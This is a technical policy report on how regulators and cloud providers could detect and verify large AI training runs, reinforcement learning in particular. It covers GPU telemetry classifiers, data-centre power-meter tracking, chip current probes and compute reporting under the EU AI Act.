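The classification stage labels large generating jobs "potentially training". They need little bandwidth between machines, but they will reach the limit on operations, and reaching any one of the three limits is enough for the label. A chatbot service of the same size gets the same label. Some developers also run generating jobs and customer services on one system. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) serves customers, runs evaluations and generates RL rollouts, so a provider might record all three as a single job.

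Seferis and Fist also treat outside traffic as a warning sign, because a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world. That rule is reasonable for pretraining in one data centre, but it would flag honest runs that teach models to use tools. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a run that taught a model to operate a computer, using desktops hosted on virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud. A relay carried screenshots, prompts and finished attempts, and the software also called outside services to judge results. Composer 2's practice environments could reach the internet through a filter, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes spread over several clusters.

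The amount of data that parallel jobs exchange is a better clue, but the limit is hard to choose. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by its expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters and had an estimated 235,000 updates according to Epoch AI, the product is about 630 petabytes at four bytes per parameter. Dividing that by 100 gives a limit of 6.3 petabytes, while dividing it by 10,000 gives 63 terabytes.

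The RL run in the earlier example sent each generating site 8.4 petabytes in 58 days. The 94% reduction that Fireworks AI reports would bring this down to about half a petabyte, between the lower and higher limits. RL therefore needs its own limit, but a low one would catch much ordinary traffic, since a flow of 63 terabytes in 58 days averages only about 100 megabits a second.

Traffic back to the learning chips may be easier to notice. Composer 2's generating servers returned a record of which experts the model had used for every token. Such a record can reach terabytes per step, based on the earlier estimate for Xiaomi's model. But the data may not travel directly between the jobs. Cursor exchanged weight updates through cloud storage, as did the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B. A provider that measured only the connections between its customers' machines would see two jobs that each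 communicated with a storage service. The storage company's logs could show that both jobs used the same files.

Splitting a run between companies creates a more basic problem, because the method adds up jobs under one customer's identifier. In an arrangement like Cursor's, the developer rents the learning chips and another company supplies the generating chips. Suppose an RL run takes 10^26 operations and learns from one rollout in four. By the earlier formulas, about 5.7 × 10^25 operations would appear in the generating company's records and 4.3 × 10^25 in the developer's. Neither share reaches the threshold, and the generating company's records would also include work for its other customers.

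A verifier could close this gap by requiring reports from companies that sell inference, much as the January 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to identify their customers. These companies are well placed to recognise RL. Fireworks AI describes its service for RL customers as a normal inference deployment with a few additions, and it has to load new weights as the customer's training produces them. It therefore knows which customers are running RL and how many chip-hours they use, even if the cloud provider that rents it the chips does not.

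## Telling training from inference with chip readings

Seferis and Fist's method for linking split runs works only if each provider can tell which jobs on its own chips might be training. In June 2026, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which tests whether a chip's ordinary readings are enough to tell. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI development, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia. They built a classifier, a program that decides from a short stretch of readings whether a chip is training a model.

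### Nine readings, once a second

The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's management software, NVML, supplies on every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016:

- the share of time the processor is busy, and the share of time the memory is busy
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data the chip sends and receives over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the machine

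Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the job, and they contain no code, training data or weights. They also take little space to store, since 100,000 chips produce about 78 billion numbers a day, or roughly 300 gigabytes at four bytes each. But existing logs may be too sparse. Crusoe takes one reading a minute, so half of all 30-second periods would contain no reading.

More detailed measurements are possible, but they greatly slow the job being measured. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an Nvidia profiling tool to check the size of a model during inference. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. The project's code, published under the name sept-usc, tests whether a model is at least or at most as large as claimed, but does not test for training. A verifier could still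 occasionally use this kind of check on the parameter count that a developer declares, since both formulas for counting operations depend on it.

Even simple readings can reveal commercial information. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a research cluster. Using 60 seconds of seven readings, taken about nine times a second, their best classifier correctly identified which of 26 types of neural network was running in 93% of cases. Several recordings could come from the same job, so this figure is inflated if recordings from one job appeared in both the training and test data. The result is evidence that a provider could learn what sort of model a customer is building. It is weaker evidence that readings can separate AI from other computing, which is what Rahman and Tajdari cite it for, because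 all the labelled jobs were AI training.

### From readings to a label

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculate 166 numbers, called features, for each. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average, range and spread, with 13 for each of the nine readings. Another 15 compare processor activity, power and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier, which reveals any regular rhythm. The remaining 34 include the ratio of power to activity, the rate at which memory fills up and the share of time the chip is idle.

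The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The software chooses each tree's tests automatically, using a different random selection of labelled examples so that the trees do not all make the same mistakes. The trees' combined votes give a probability that the chip is training.

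A simpler method that only adds up the weighted features was right about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the forest. Much of the useful information is therefore in combinations of features.

For practical use, a workload's chip readings go through two random forests in turn. The first separates AI from other computing, such as rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The second separates training from inference by how the readings vary over time, ignoring absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. This makes it less likely to mistake a small chip training at full power for a large one doing inference.

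### What gives training away

A training step includes a backward pass, so it takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass over the same tokens. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer cannot avoid this extra computation without giving up training, and they expect features based on energy to become more important as developers learn to manipulate the others.

This argument holds for a fixed number of tokens, but the classifier measures only power over time, not how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip running inference can draw as much power as one running training if it processes three times as many tokens in the same time. A model also processes all the tokens in a long prompt together, much as it does in training.

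On one type of H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 configurations of non-training work did for every byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. Similarly, a monitoring tool described in the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* has a rule for heavy arithmetic that puts training and large-scale inference in a single category.

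Changes in the readings over time are more informative. A training job repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip and found the update particularly easy to recognise. Readings taken once a second can only capture cycles that last at least two seconds.

### Results and how they arose

The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other computing. The runs used nine Nvidia chip models, six for data centres and three for consumers, and no machine had more than eight chips. The average run lasted under three minutes, and the whole experiment used about 117 GPU-hours.

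The classifier's main reported accuracy is 98.2%. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The paper reports several other accuracy figures, which differ mainly in the data the classifier was trained on.

| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The particular runs, with disguised training included | 98.2% |
| The particular runs, without disguises | 100% |
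| The particular runs, when all examples came from one chip model | 95.1% to 100%, depending on the model |
| A whole workload, without disguises | 97.6% on average |
| A chip model | 100% for eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% for the B200 |

The first test kept all the windows from each run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had already seen part of, though it could have seen other runs of the same program. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately disguised, which made 98.2% harder to achieve. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92% on kinds of disguise it had not seen, and fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

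The last row tests whether a regulator could use the classifier on a new chip without retraining it. Accuracy on the B200 was high (99.4% in the text, 99.8% in the table of results), probably in part because the same programs had run on the other eight chip models. The classifier needs varied examples to learn from. One that had learned from a single consumer chip model was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips.

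The fourth row is closest to the situation of a provider faced with an unfamiliar job, and 97.6% is still a good result. But the experiment covered only a small part of the work done in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users, which is how a chatbot service works, as one of the gaps. They also did not test clusters of several machines, training of models above 70 billion parameters, or the AI chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design.

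### False alarms at scale

At a large provider, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce a very large number of false alarms. If 100,000 chips were all doing permitted work, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them in every window. With a new window every 30 seconds, that adds up to nearly nine million flags a day.

Most of the flags would be wrong if training were rare. Suppose another 1,000 chips were training. The classifier would flag 989 of them along with about 3,060 of the others, so only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. In the experiment, where most of the runs were training, 97% of the flags were correct.

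A provider would not act on a single window, and combining results over time should reduce false alarms. If each error were independent of the last, only about three of the 100,000 chips would produce three false alarms in a row. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a service that reads long documents may resemble training for as long as it runs. If 3% of the chips ran such services, the provider would keep flagging the same 3,000 however long it waited.

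Combining results by customer has a similar strength and weakness. In a given window, a customer running varied permitted work on 1,000 chips would have about 30 flagged, whereas one using them all for training would have about 990, so the two are easy to tell apart. But if a customer runs one program on all 1,000 chips and it happens to look like training, nearly all of them could be flagged by mistake. The provider would then need to ask what the program was.

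The provider can also raise the probability threshold for flagging a chip, which reduces false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a lower threshold than a provider that does not want to annoy its customers. A regulator would first need to know the false-alarm rate for real chatbot services, which these experiments did not measure.

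### Protecting the readings from tampering

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption when the provider controls the machine and the customer controls only its own programs. It fails when the developer runs its own data centre, and it is doubtful on bare-metal clusters, where the customer could report false numbers.

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for a system that could withstand this:

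1. The monitor must read the values through a path that the operator cannot alter.
2. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in the hardware, and the system must prevent anyone from sending an old recording again.
3. The machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring software and classifier.

Current chips don't meet these conditions. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that someone who controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. In a later funding proposal on the website Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman accepts that the system is vulnerable and plans to add outside sensors for power, heat, sound and magnetic fields.

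Monfared and colleagues look for methods that don't need trusted readings. In their most practical one, a verifier fills most of a chip's memory with 60 gigabytes of random data, then sends puzzles at unpredictable moments that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. On an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host machine's memory instead. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

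This method could expose heavy use of a chip that a developer had promised to leave idle. It is less suitable for chips doing permitted work, because that work needs the memory. Monfared and colleagues did not compare training with inference and gave no error rates, so their method does not replace the classifier.

### What the readings could show in a reinforcement-learning run

Rahman and Tajdari mention no RL workload in their paper's main text or appendix. The 446 undisguised training runs consisted of supervised training, in which a model learns from fixed examples, and fine-tuning, some of it on several chips. How well the classifier would do on RL is therefore unknown, though the way an RL run works gives some idea.

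A chip that only generates rollouts should look like inference, because it runs forward passes with fixed weights and no backward passes. The label "inference" would be correct, so a more accurate classifier would give the same answer. The chips that train on the rollouts do run backward passes and should look more like training.

A verifier that counts only the chips labelled "training" could miss most of the run. In the earlier example, the model learns from one rollout in four, and only about 7,900 of the 50,000 chips do the learning. Even with perfect labels, the verifier would count only 1.6 × 10^25 of the run's 3.7 × 10^25 operations.

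A synchronous run that uses the same chips for generation and training would be easier to detect, because every chip spends part of each step training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) measured a synchronous run with a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the model wrote longer answers. If the chips were shared, their labels would switch between inference and training at every step. Few other jobs would alternate this regularly for weeks. The classifier judges each window separately, so a second program would have to look for the pattern.

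Other signs may also mark the change from one phase to the next. Power should fall as the last long rollouts finish, then rise when learning begins. In one setup on H200 chips, *TIDE* (2026) found that uneven rollouts wasted 12.6% of chip-hours spent generating. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes lowering the chips' clock speed to save energy, with separate settings for generating and learning. Doing this would make the phases visible in one of the nine readings.

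Other designs would make the pattern less clear. *CTRL* (2026) describes a system that generates and learns on the same chip at the same time. In some RL runs, the model also scores every token of the finished rollouts. This step needs only a forward pass but processes many tokens together, so a classifier might label it as either training or inference.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can build other agents, provides a little direct evidence. It shows chip activity during one agent run on each of six tasks. Pretraining kept all four chips busy almost continuously, whereas RL used them in short bursts separated by idle periods. Developers with thousands of chips have strong financial reasons to remove these idle periods, so large RL runs may look much steadier.

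### Readings from a whole cluster

Combining readings from many chips could reveal connections that no single chip shows. Prime Intellect's run used 128 chips for learning and 352 for generating. A provider with good labels would see the same customer using a small group of chips for training and a larger group for inference. The provider would still need evidence that the two groups were working together.

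The arrival of new weights could help tell training from inference. Prime Intellect's generating servers paused to load each 212-gigabyte copy, which takes about four seconds to arrive over one of a server's network connections at full speed. All the generating chips might therefore show a pause and a burst of incoming data at nearly the same moment, once in every 25-minute step. Readings taken every second would catch several seconds of this, but Crusoe's readings, taken once a minute, would usually miss it.

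The burst would last only about a tenth of a second if the developer sent just the weights that had changed, as Ruan and colleagues did. When another company generates the rollouts, a verifier would also need readings from both companies, timed by clocks synchronized to within about a second.

Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to recognise than training on one, and they attribute this partly to regular traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips in a machine. None of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected its side effects, such as regular changes in power. They suggest adding NVLink readings and direct measurements of arithmetic activity, which Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software can supply. In RL, these additions should make the learning group easier to identify, but they would not show what the generating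 group's output was for.

Network records are better evidence than chip readings of whether a cluster is training or running inference. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap a cluster's network as the main source of evidence, and says they could help distinguish inference from training. A tap could record new weights going to the chips that generate rollouts and the rollouts coming back, whereas chip readings show only how much data moved and when.

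## Detecting training from a data centre's power draw

A developer that controls its own machines can falsify chip readings. Readings from a power meter on the site's supply cable are harder to falsify, because the verifier can own and seal the meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in simulation whether such a meter could reveal a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had judged it "likely difficult" to classify chip activity from power consumption when a well-resourced state was trying to cheat.

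### The beat in the power supply

In synchronous training, all the chips work on the same update. Each chip calculates its share, then the chips exchange results before starting again. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls regularly. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, describes large swings of this kind in jobs on tens of thousands of chips.

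Kimpson and colleagues assume roughly one training cycle a second (1 Hz). The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and their power draw drops by about 30% while they exchange results. If the chips draw 50 megawatts at full load, the swing is about 15 megawatts. A chatbot's servers handle separate requests at different moments, so the rises and falls in their power draw largely cancel out. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also states that inference does not create similar patterns.

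Grid engineers care about the beat because it can disturb power lines and generators. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, put the swings from large training jobs at tens of megawatts, with frequencies of 0.05 to 1 Hz. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a year of grid measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion showed a data-centre load cycling at about 0.4 Hz, which engineers first mistook for a fault in the grid's stability. A computing rhythm can therefore still be detectable after passing through the power equipment between the chips and the grid. The instruments used for such measurements typically report 30 or 60 times a second, far more often than Kimpson and colleagues' method needs.

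Power draw in a frontier run could rise and fall more slowly than the simulations assume. If a 58-day run makes 235,000 updates, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, each update takes about 21 seconds. Power would then swing at about 0.05 Hz, while the detector searches only from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. Exchanges within each update might still produce faster swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which power swings from once a second to once every tens of seconds, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. A verifier could search for slower swings, but would need longer recordings.

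### Following a beat that drifts

The beat's frequency also drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole run. Such problems can reduce speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. A 10% slowdown moves a 1 Hz beat to 0.9 Hz, which a test for one fixed frequency may miss.

Kimpson and colleagues borrow a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, called a Viterbi tracker. It divides a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds each. For each slice, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies in the search range, then looks for a path through the slices that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around. Each frequency in each slice gets a contrast score:

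L = ln(strength at this frequency ÷ median strength across the range in the same slice)

A frequency of median strength scores 0, and one 20 times as strong scores about 3. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in power from looking like a beat. The score of a whole path is:

V = (sum of L along the path − λ × frequency steps along the path) ÷ number of slices

The first term rewards a path for staying on strong frequencies. The second subtracts a penalty, λ, each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away, between slices. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. Dividing by the number of slices makes recordings of different lengths comparable. The tracker finds the path with the highest V and reports training if that V exceeds a threshold.

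If a beat is 20 times the median strength in every slice and drifts by one step in every second slice, V is about 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, compared with a threshold of about 0.91 in the main tests. In one simulated recording of inference, the best path scored 0.73 because it could only link unrelated fluctuations.

### Results in simulation

The training power model comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which studies effects on the grid. Kimpson and colleagues added the drift and wrote their own model of inference. In their simulated data centre, one large training run makes up 90% of the AI computing load, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. For comparison, they replaced the large run with inference and left the small jobs running, so the test is whether the tracker can find a dominant training run rather than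 any training at all.

At the chosen threshold, 1% of recordings without the large run would cause a false alarm. The table gives the share of training runs detected in a single five-minute window. The fixed-frequency test finds the highest peak in the whole window's spectrum.

| Typical drift of the beat | Viterbi tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
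| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

A second fixed-frequency test never detected the large run in more than 3% of the recordings that contained it. Each rate comes from 200 simulated recordings with the large run and 200 without it, so the 1% false-alarm rate means only two false alarms.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because it smooths out a one-second cycle. Rahman and Tajdari's chip readings would be too slow for this method, as would Crusoe's.

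The verifier needs at least two power readings a second. At that rate, the tracker can still find a beat faster than 1 Hz, but the beat shows up in the data as a slower one, so the verifier will get its frequency wrong. Measuring frequencies correctly across the whole search range takes about 3.4 readings a second.

### From five minutes to a whole run

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They rank each window's score against 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run and convert the rank into a multiplier, which is about 35 for a window that outscores all 5,000 and about 0.7 for an average window. The verifier multiplies a running total by each window's multiplier and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, so two top-scoring windows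 in a row would be enough to detect a run within ten minutes.

In theory, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the verifier watches a site. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, it produced three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent, but a real site could have machinery whose power draw resembles training for weeks.

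When operators tried to hide their training, the method still detected at least 87% of the hardest runs within a day. In experiments on a model with 30 million parameters, hiding the training took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, though the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

### What a detected beat can mean

The meter detects a periodic pattern in power draw, which workloads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model and tested them with three classifiers that combine or extend the tracker's evidence. All three classified every load as training in at least 97% of recordings. The loads included an ordinary program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Faster sampling or a better classifier would not solve this,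 because jobs with identical power draw produce identical recordings.

Legitimate inference can also cause periodic changes in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers under sustained load that only read prompts, and bulk jobs such as large evaluations. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) measured chips serving a model and found repeated power swings as they switched between reading prompts and writing answers, but not the large periodic drops that occur when a fine-tuning job pauses to save its progress. The real false-alarm rate depends largely on how well these swings cancel out across thousands of servers.

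Electrical equipment can also create a beat. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power controller in a single A100 chip produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This rhythm should matter less on a large cluster, because separate controllers do not switch in unison. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz that Dominion traced to a data centre's backup-power units. An unfiltered meter taking exactly two instantaneous readings a second would record this oscillation as a beat of about 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the search range. A faster meter would avoid this error. A verifier could account for beats that really are in the range by keeping a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments.

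Grid rules may force honest operators to smooth out the regular power swings that a verifier would look for. The US utility Southern Company limits a site's power swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company's cloud service uses to smooth the load, and NVIDIA has built smoothing into its GB200 chips. If a battery or similar equipment does the smoothing, the verifier can still measure the original swings by placing its meter between that equipment and the chips, but this doesn't work if the smoothing happens inside the chips.

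A beat also doesn't reliably indicate the size of a run. Total energy is a poor substitute because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these differences on A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, a power record could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because some formats allow more operations per second. A verifier with much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work, could reduce the figure to 5.9%.

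All the detection results come from simulated power data. Ko and Zhu could compare their training model only qualitatively with real recordings, because site measurements are proprietary. Nobody has checked the inference model against measurements. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test on real multi-chip training but do not yet have the hardware. A single chip can't replace that test because it has no other chips to wait for. On one busy A100, the beat changed power by only about 0.4%.

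### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment used real hardware but at a much smaller scale. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second. The jobs included training and inference with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. They reached their 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference to accuracy, though that still left about 39,000 readings a second.

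| | Site meter | Probe on a chip's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulation | 930 recordings of one H200 |
| Sign of training | Regular beat across many chips | Pattern within one chip, especially the weight update |
| Recording | Five minutes, at least 2 readings a second | Five seconds, 10 million readings a second |
| Detection | At least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | 97% of all jobs classified correctly |
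| Equipment for 50,000 chips | One meter, or a few | Up to 50,000 probes |

The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show which method is better. The probe works without a synchronised cluster and can distinguish some jobs that have the same slow rhythm. However, every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. In a run with 21 seconds between updates, most five-second recordings would contain none.

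Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe differently. The verifier records the chip doing its declared work, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200 with a small model, this check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, detected all 188 periods of undeclared training on the test day, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 50,000 probes would raise about 136,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is far too few to estimate the rate reliably. The method also depends on the original recordings being complete and genuine.

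Neither probe experiment included reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a probe, like chip readings, should be able to identify only the chips that update the model. Kimpson's check would pass the chips that generate outputs if the developer had declared inference.

### Whether reinforcement learning has a beat

No published measurement shows whether RL training produces a regular swing in power draw at a site meter. In a synchronous RL run, the chips spend minutes generating rollouts, during which their power draw does not rise and fall together. A regular swing could appear only during learning, and its frequency would depend on how often the chips exchange results. If they do so for every small batch, power may swing at about 1 Hz for several minutes. If they mainly do so once per RL step, each swing lasts as long as the step, which took 25 minutes in Prime Intellect's run.

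In an asynchronous run, the learning chips' power draw may still rise and fall regularly, but the generating chips add a large load with no regular pattern. In the earlier example of an RL run that learns from one rollout in four, about 16% of the chips do the learning. If all chips drew similar power and the learning chips' power dropped by 30% at each exchange, the site's total would fall by only about 5%.

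Measurements from a real run suggest that the swing could be even smaller. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, whose RL stage was asynchronous. Generating chips drew an estimated 600 watts each, while learning chips averaged 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for rollouts. For one of the models, the two groups used equal chip-hours, but the learning chips used only 18% of the energy.

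Kimpson and colleagues' simulations give only partial guidance on RL. The tracker found every training run even when the run made up as little as 20% of the load, but the rest of the load was small training jobs, not rollout generation. In a separate test of asynchronous training, the three classifiers caught between 47% and 100% of recordings. That test represented asynchrony as an irregular beat and did not model generation, so it is weak evidence about RL. If the developer generates rollouts at another site, that site's meter may record only inference.

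RL may produce slower power cycles that a different detector could find. When separate groups of chips take turns working, the site's power may change at each handover. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a controller that would make this change larger by slowing waiting chips to 345 megahertz, from a normal peak of 1,980 on the H100. Recording 300 cycles at 1 Hz takes five minutes, but recording 300 RL steps of 25 minutes each would take more than five days. Recording for that long is feasible when a run lasts weeks, though cooling and customer demand also vary over minutes and hours.

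Weight updates could leave a clearer trace. If all the generating servers paused together to load new weights, as they may have done in Prime Intellect's run, site power would dip for several seconds once per step. In NVIDIA's experiments, the chips also had to reprocess the unfinished rollouts after loading, which might briefly raise power after the dip. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker would probably miss these changes because they are rare and it looks for a continuous periodic signal. Staggered or very short updates would make the changes less distinct.

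The NVIDIA experiments measured synchronous and asynchronous RL on up to 80 H100 chips, sampling each chip's energy use every 200 milliseconds, fast enough to record a 1 Hz beat. But the published figures are averages for each phase and setting, which don't show the beat, and they exclude other processors, networks and cooling.

Researchers could settle the question by putting an outside meter on a cluster of several hundred chips and taking about ten readings a second for a week. They would need to record a synchronous RL run, an asynchronous one, a pretraining run and a busy chatbot service on the same machines, with separate meters for the generating and learning groups. The developer's logs would give the exact times of weight updates and pauses. The researchers could then run the tracker on the site's total power and measure how often it detected each RL run and how often it mistook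 the chatbot for training.

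## Checking declared training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, with more than 10^25 operations. The regulator therefore starts with a declared figure to check. EU law calls the developer the model's "provider", which here does not mean a cloud company.

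### The duties and the AI Office's powers

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to *Article 52*, a European Commission web page with the law as amended to 27 July 2026.

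Developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must record the number of operations, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give these records on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. Openly released models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

| Duty or power | Provision | Status in December 2026 |
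|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations | Articles 51 and 52 | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| Document compute, training time and energy | Article 53 and Annex XI | Applies since 2 August 2025; developers have until 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Request documents and information | Article 91 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Article 92 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
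| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Article 101 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; detailed procedure still in draft in October |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the required documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. A developer that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can examine the model and its source code under Article 92, which does not mention compute logs or visits to data centres.

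*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold, the notification duty or the power to request information. It also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests to those two companies concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. There appears to be no public case yet of the AI Office challenging a declared compute figure.

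The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, there would be about three to eight models for each employee. The draft procedure for fines would give the office up to ten years to impose one (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

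### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* that developers should generally count toward this total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and the learning part of RL | Yes |
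| Generating training data that the developer keeps private, including samples it discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of another model whose weights the developer builds on | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers, or one whose outputs the new model learns to imitate | No |

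In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100. The counting rules do not mention rollouts by name, but a rollout is normally private text that a model generates for training, so this rule should cover rollouts, including discarded ones. The rule has no exception for text generated on another company's chips, so a developer in an arrangement like Cursor's, where Fireworks AI generated the rollouts, would have to count them.

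The guidelines are less clear about scoring. They exclude the compute used to train a scoring model but do not address the compute used to run it. The scores determine what the model learns from each attempt, so running the scoring model probably counts under the general rule. Scoring took 13% of the cost of Xiaomi's RL run, enough to matter for a model near the threshold.

Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count the generation of training data only if the data depends on the current state of the model being trained. For example, they would count both generating moves and learning from them for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating a move took about 500 times as many operations as learning from it. They would exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, and apparently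 also rollouts that the developer never trains on.

The Commission's rule is harder to evade because a developer cannot exclude rollouts from the count by saving them as a reusable dataset. The developer could exclude them by publishing the dataset, but that would give its rivals the training data.

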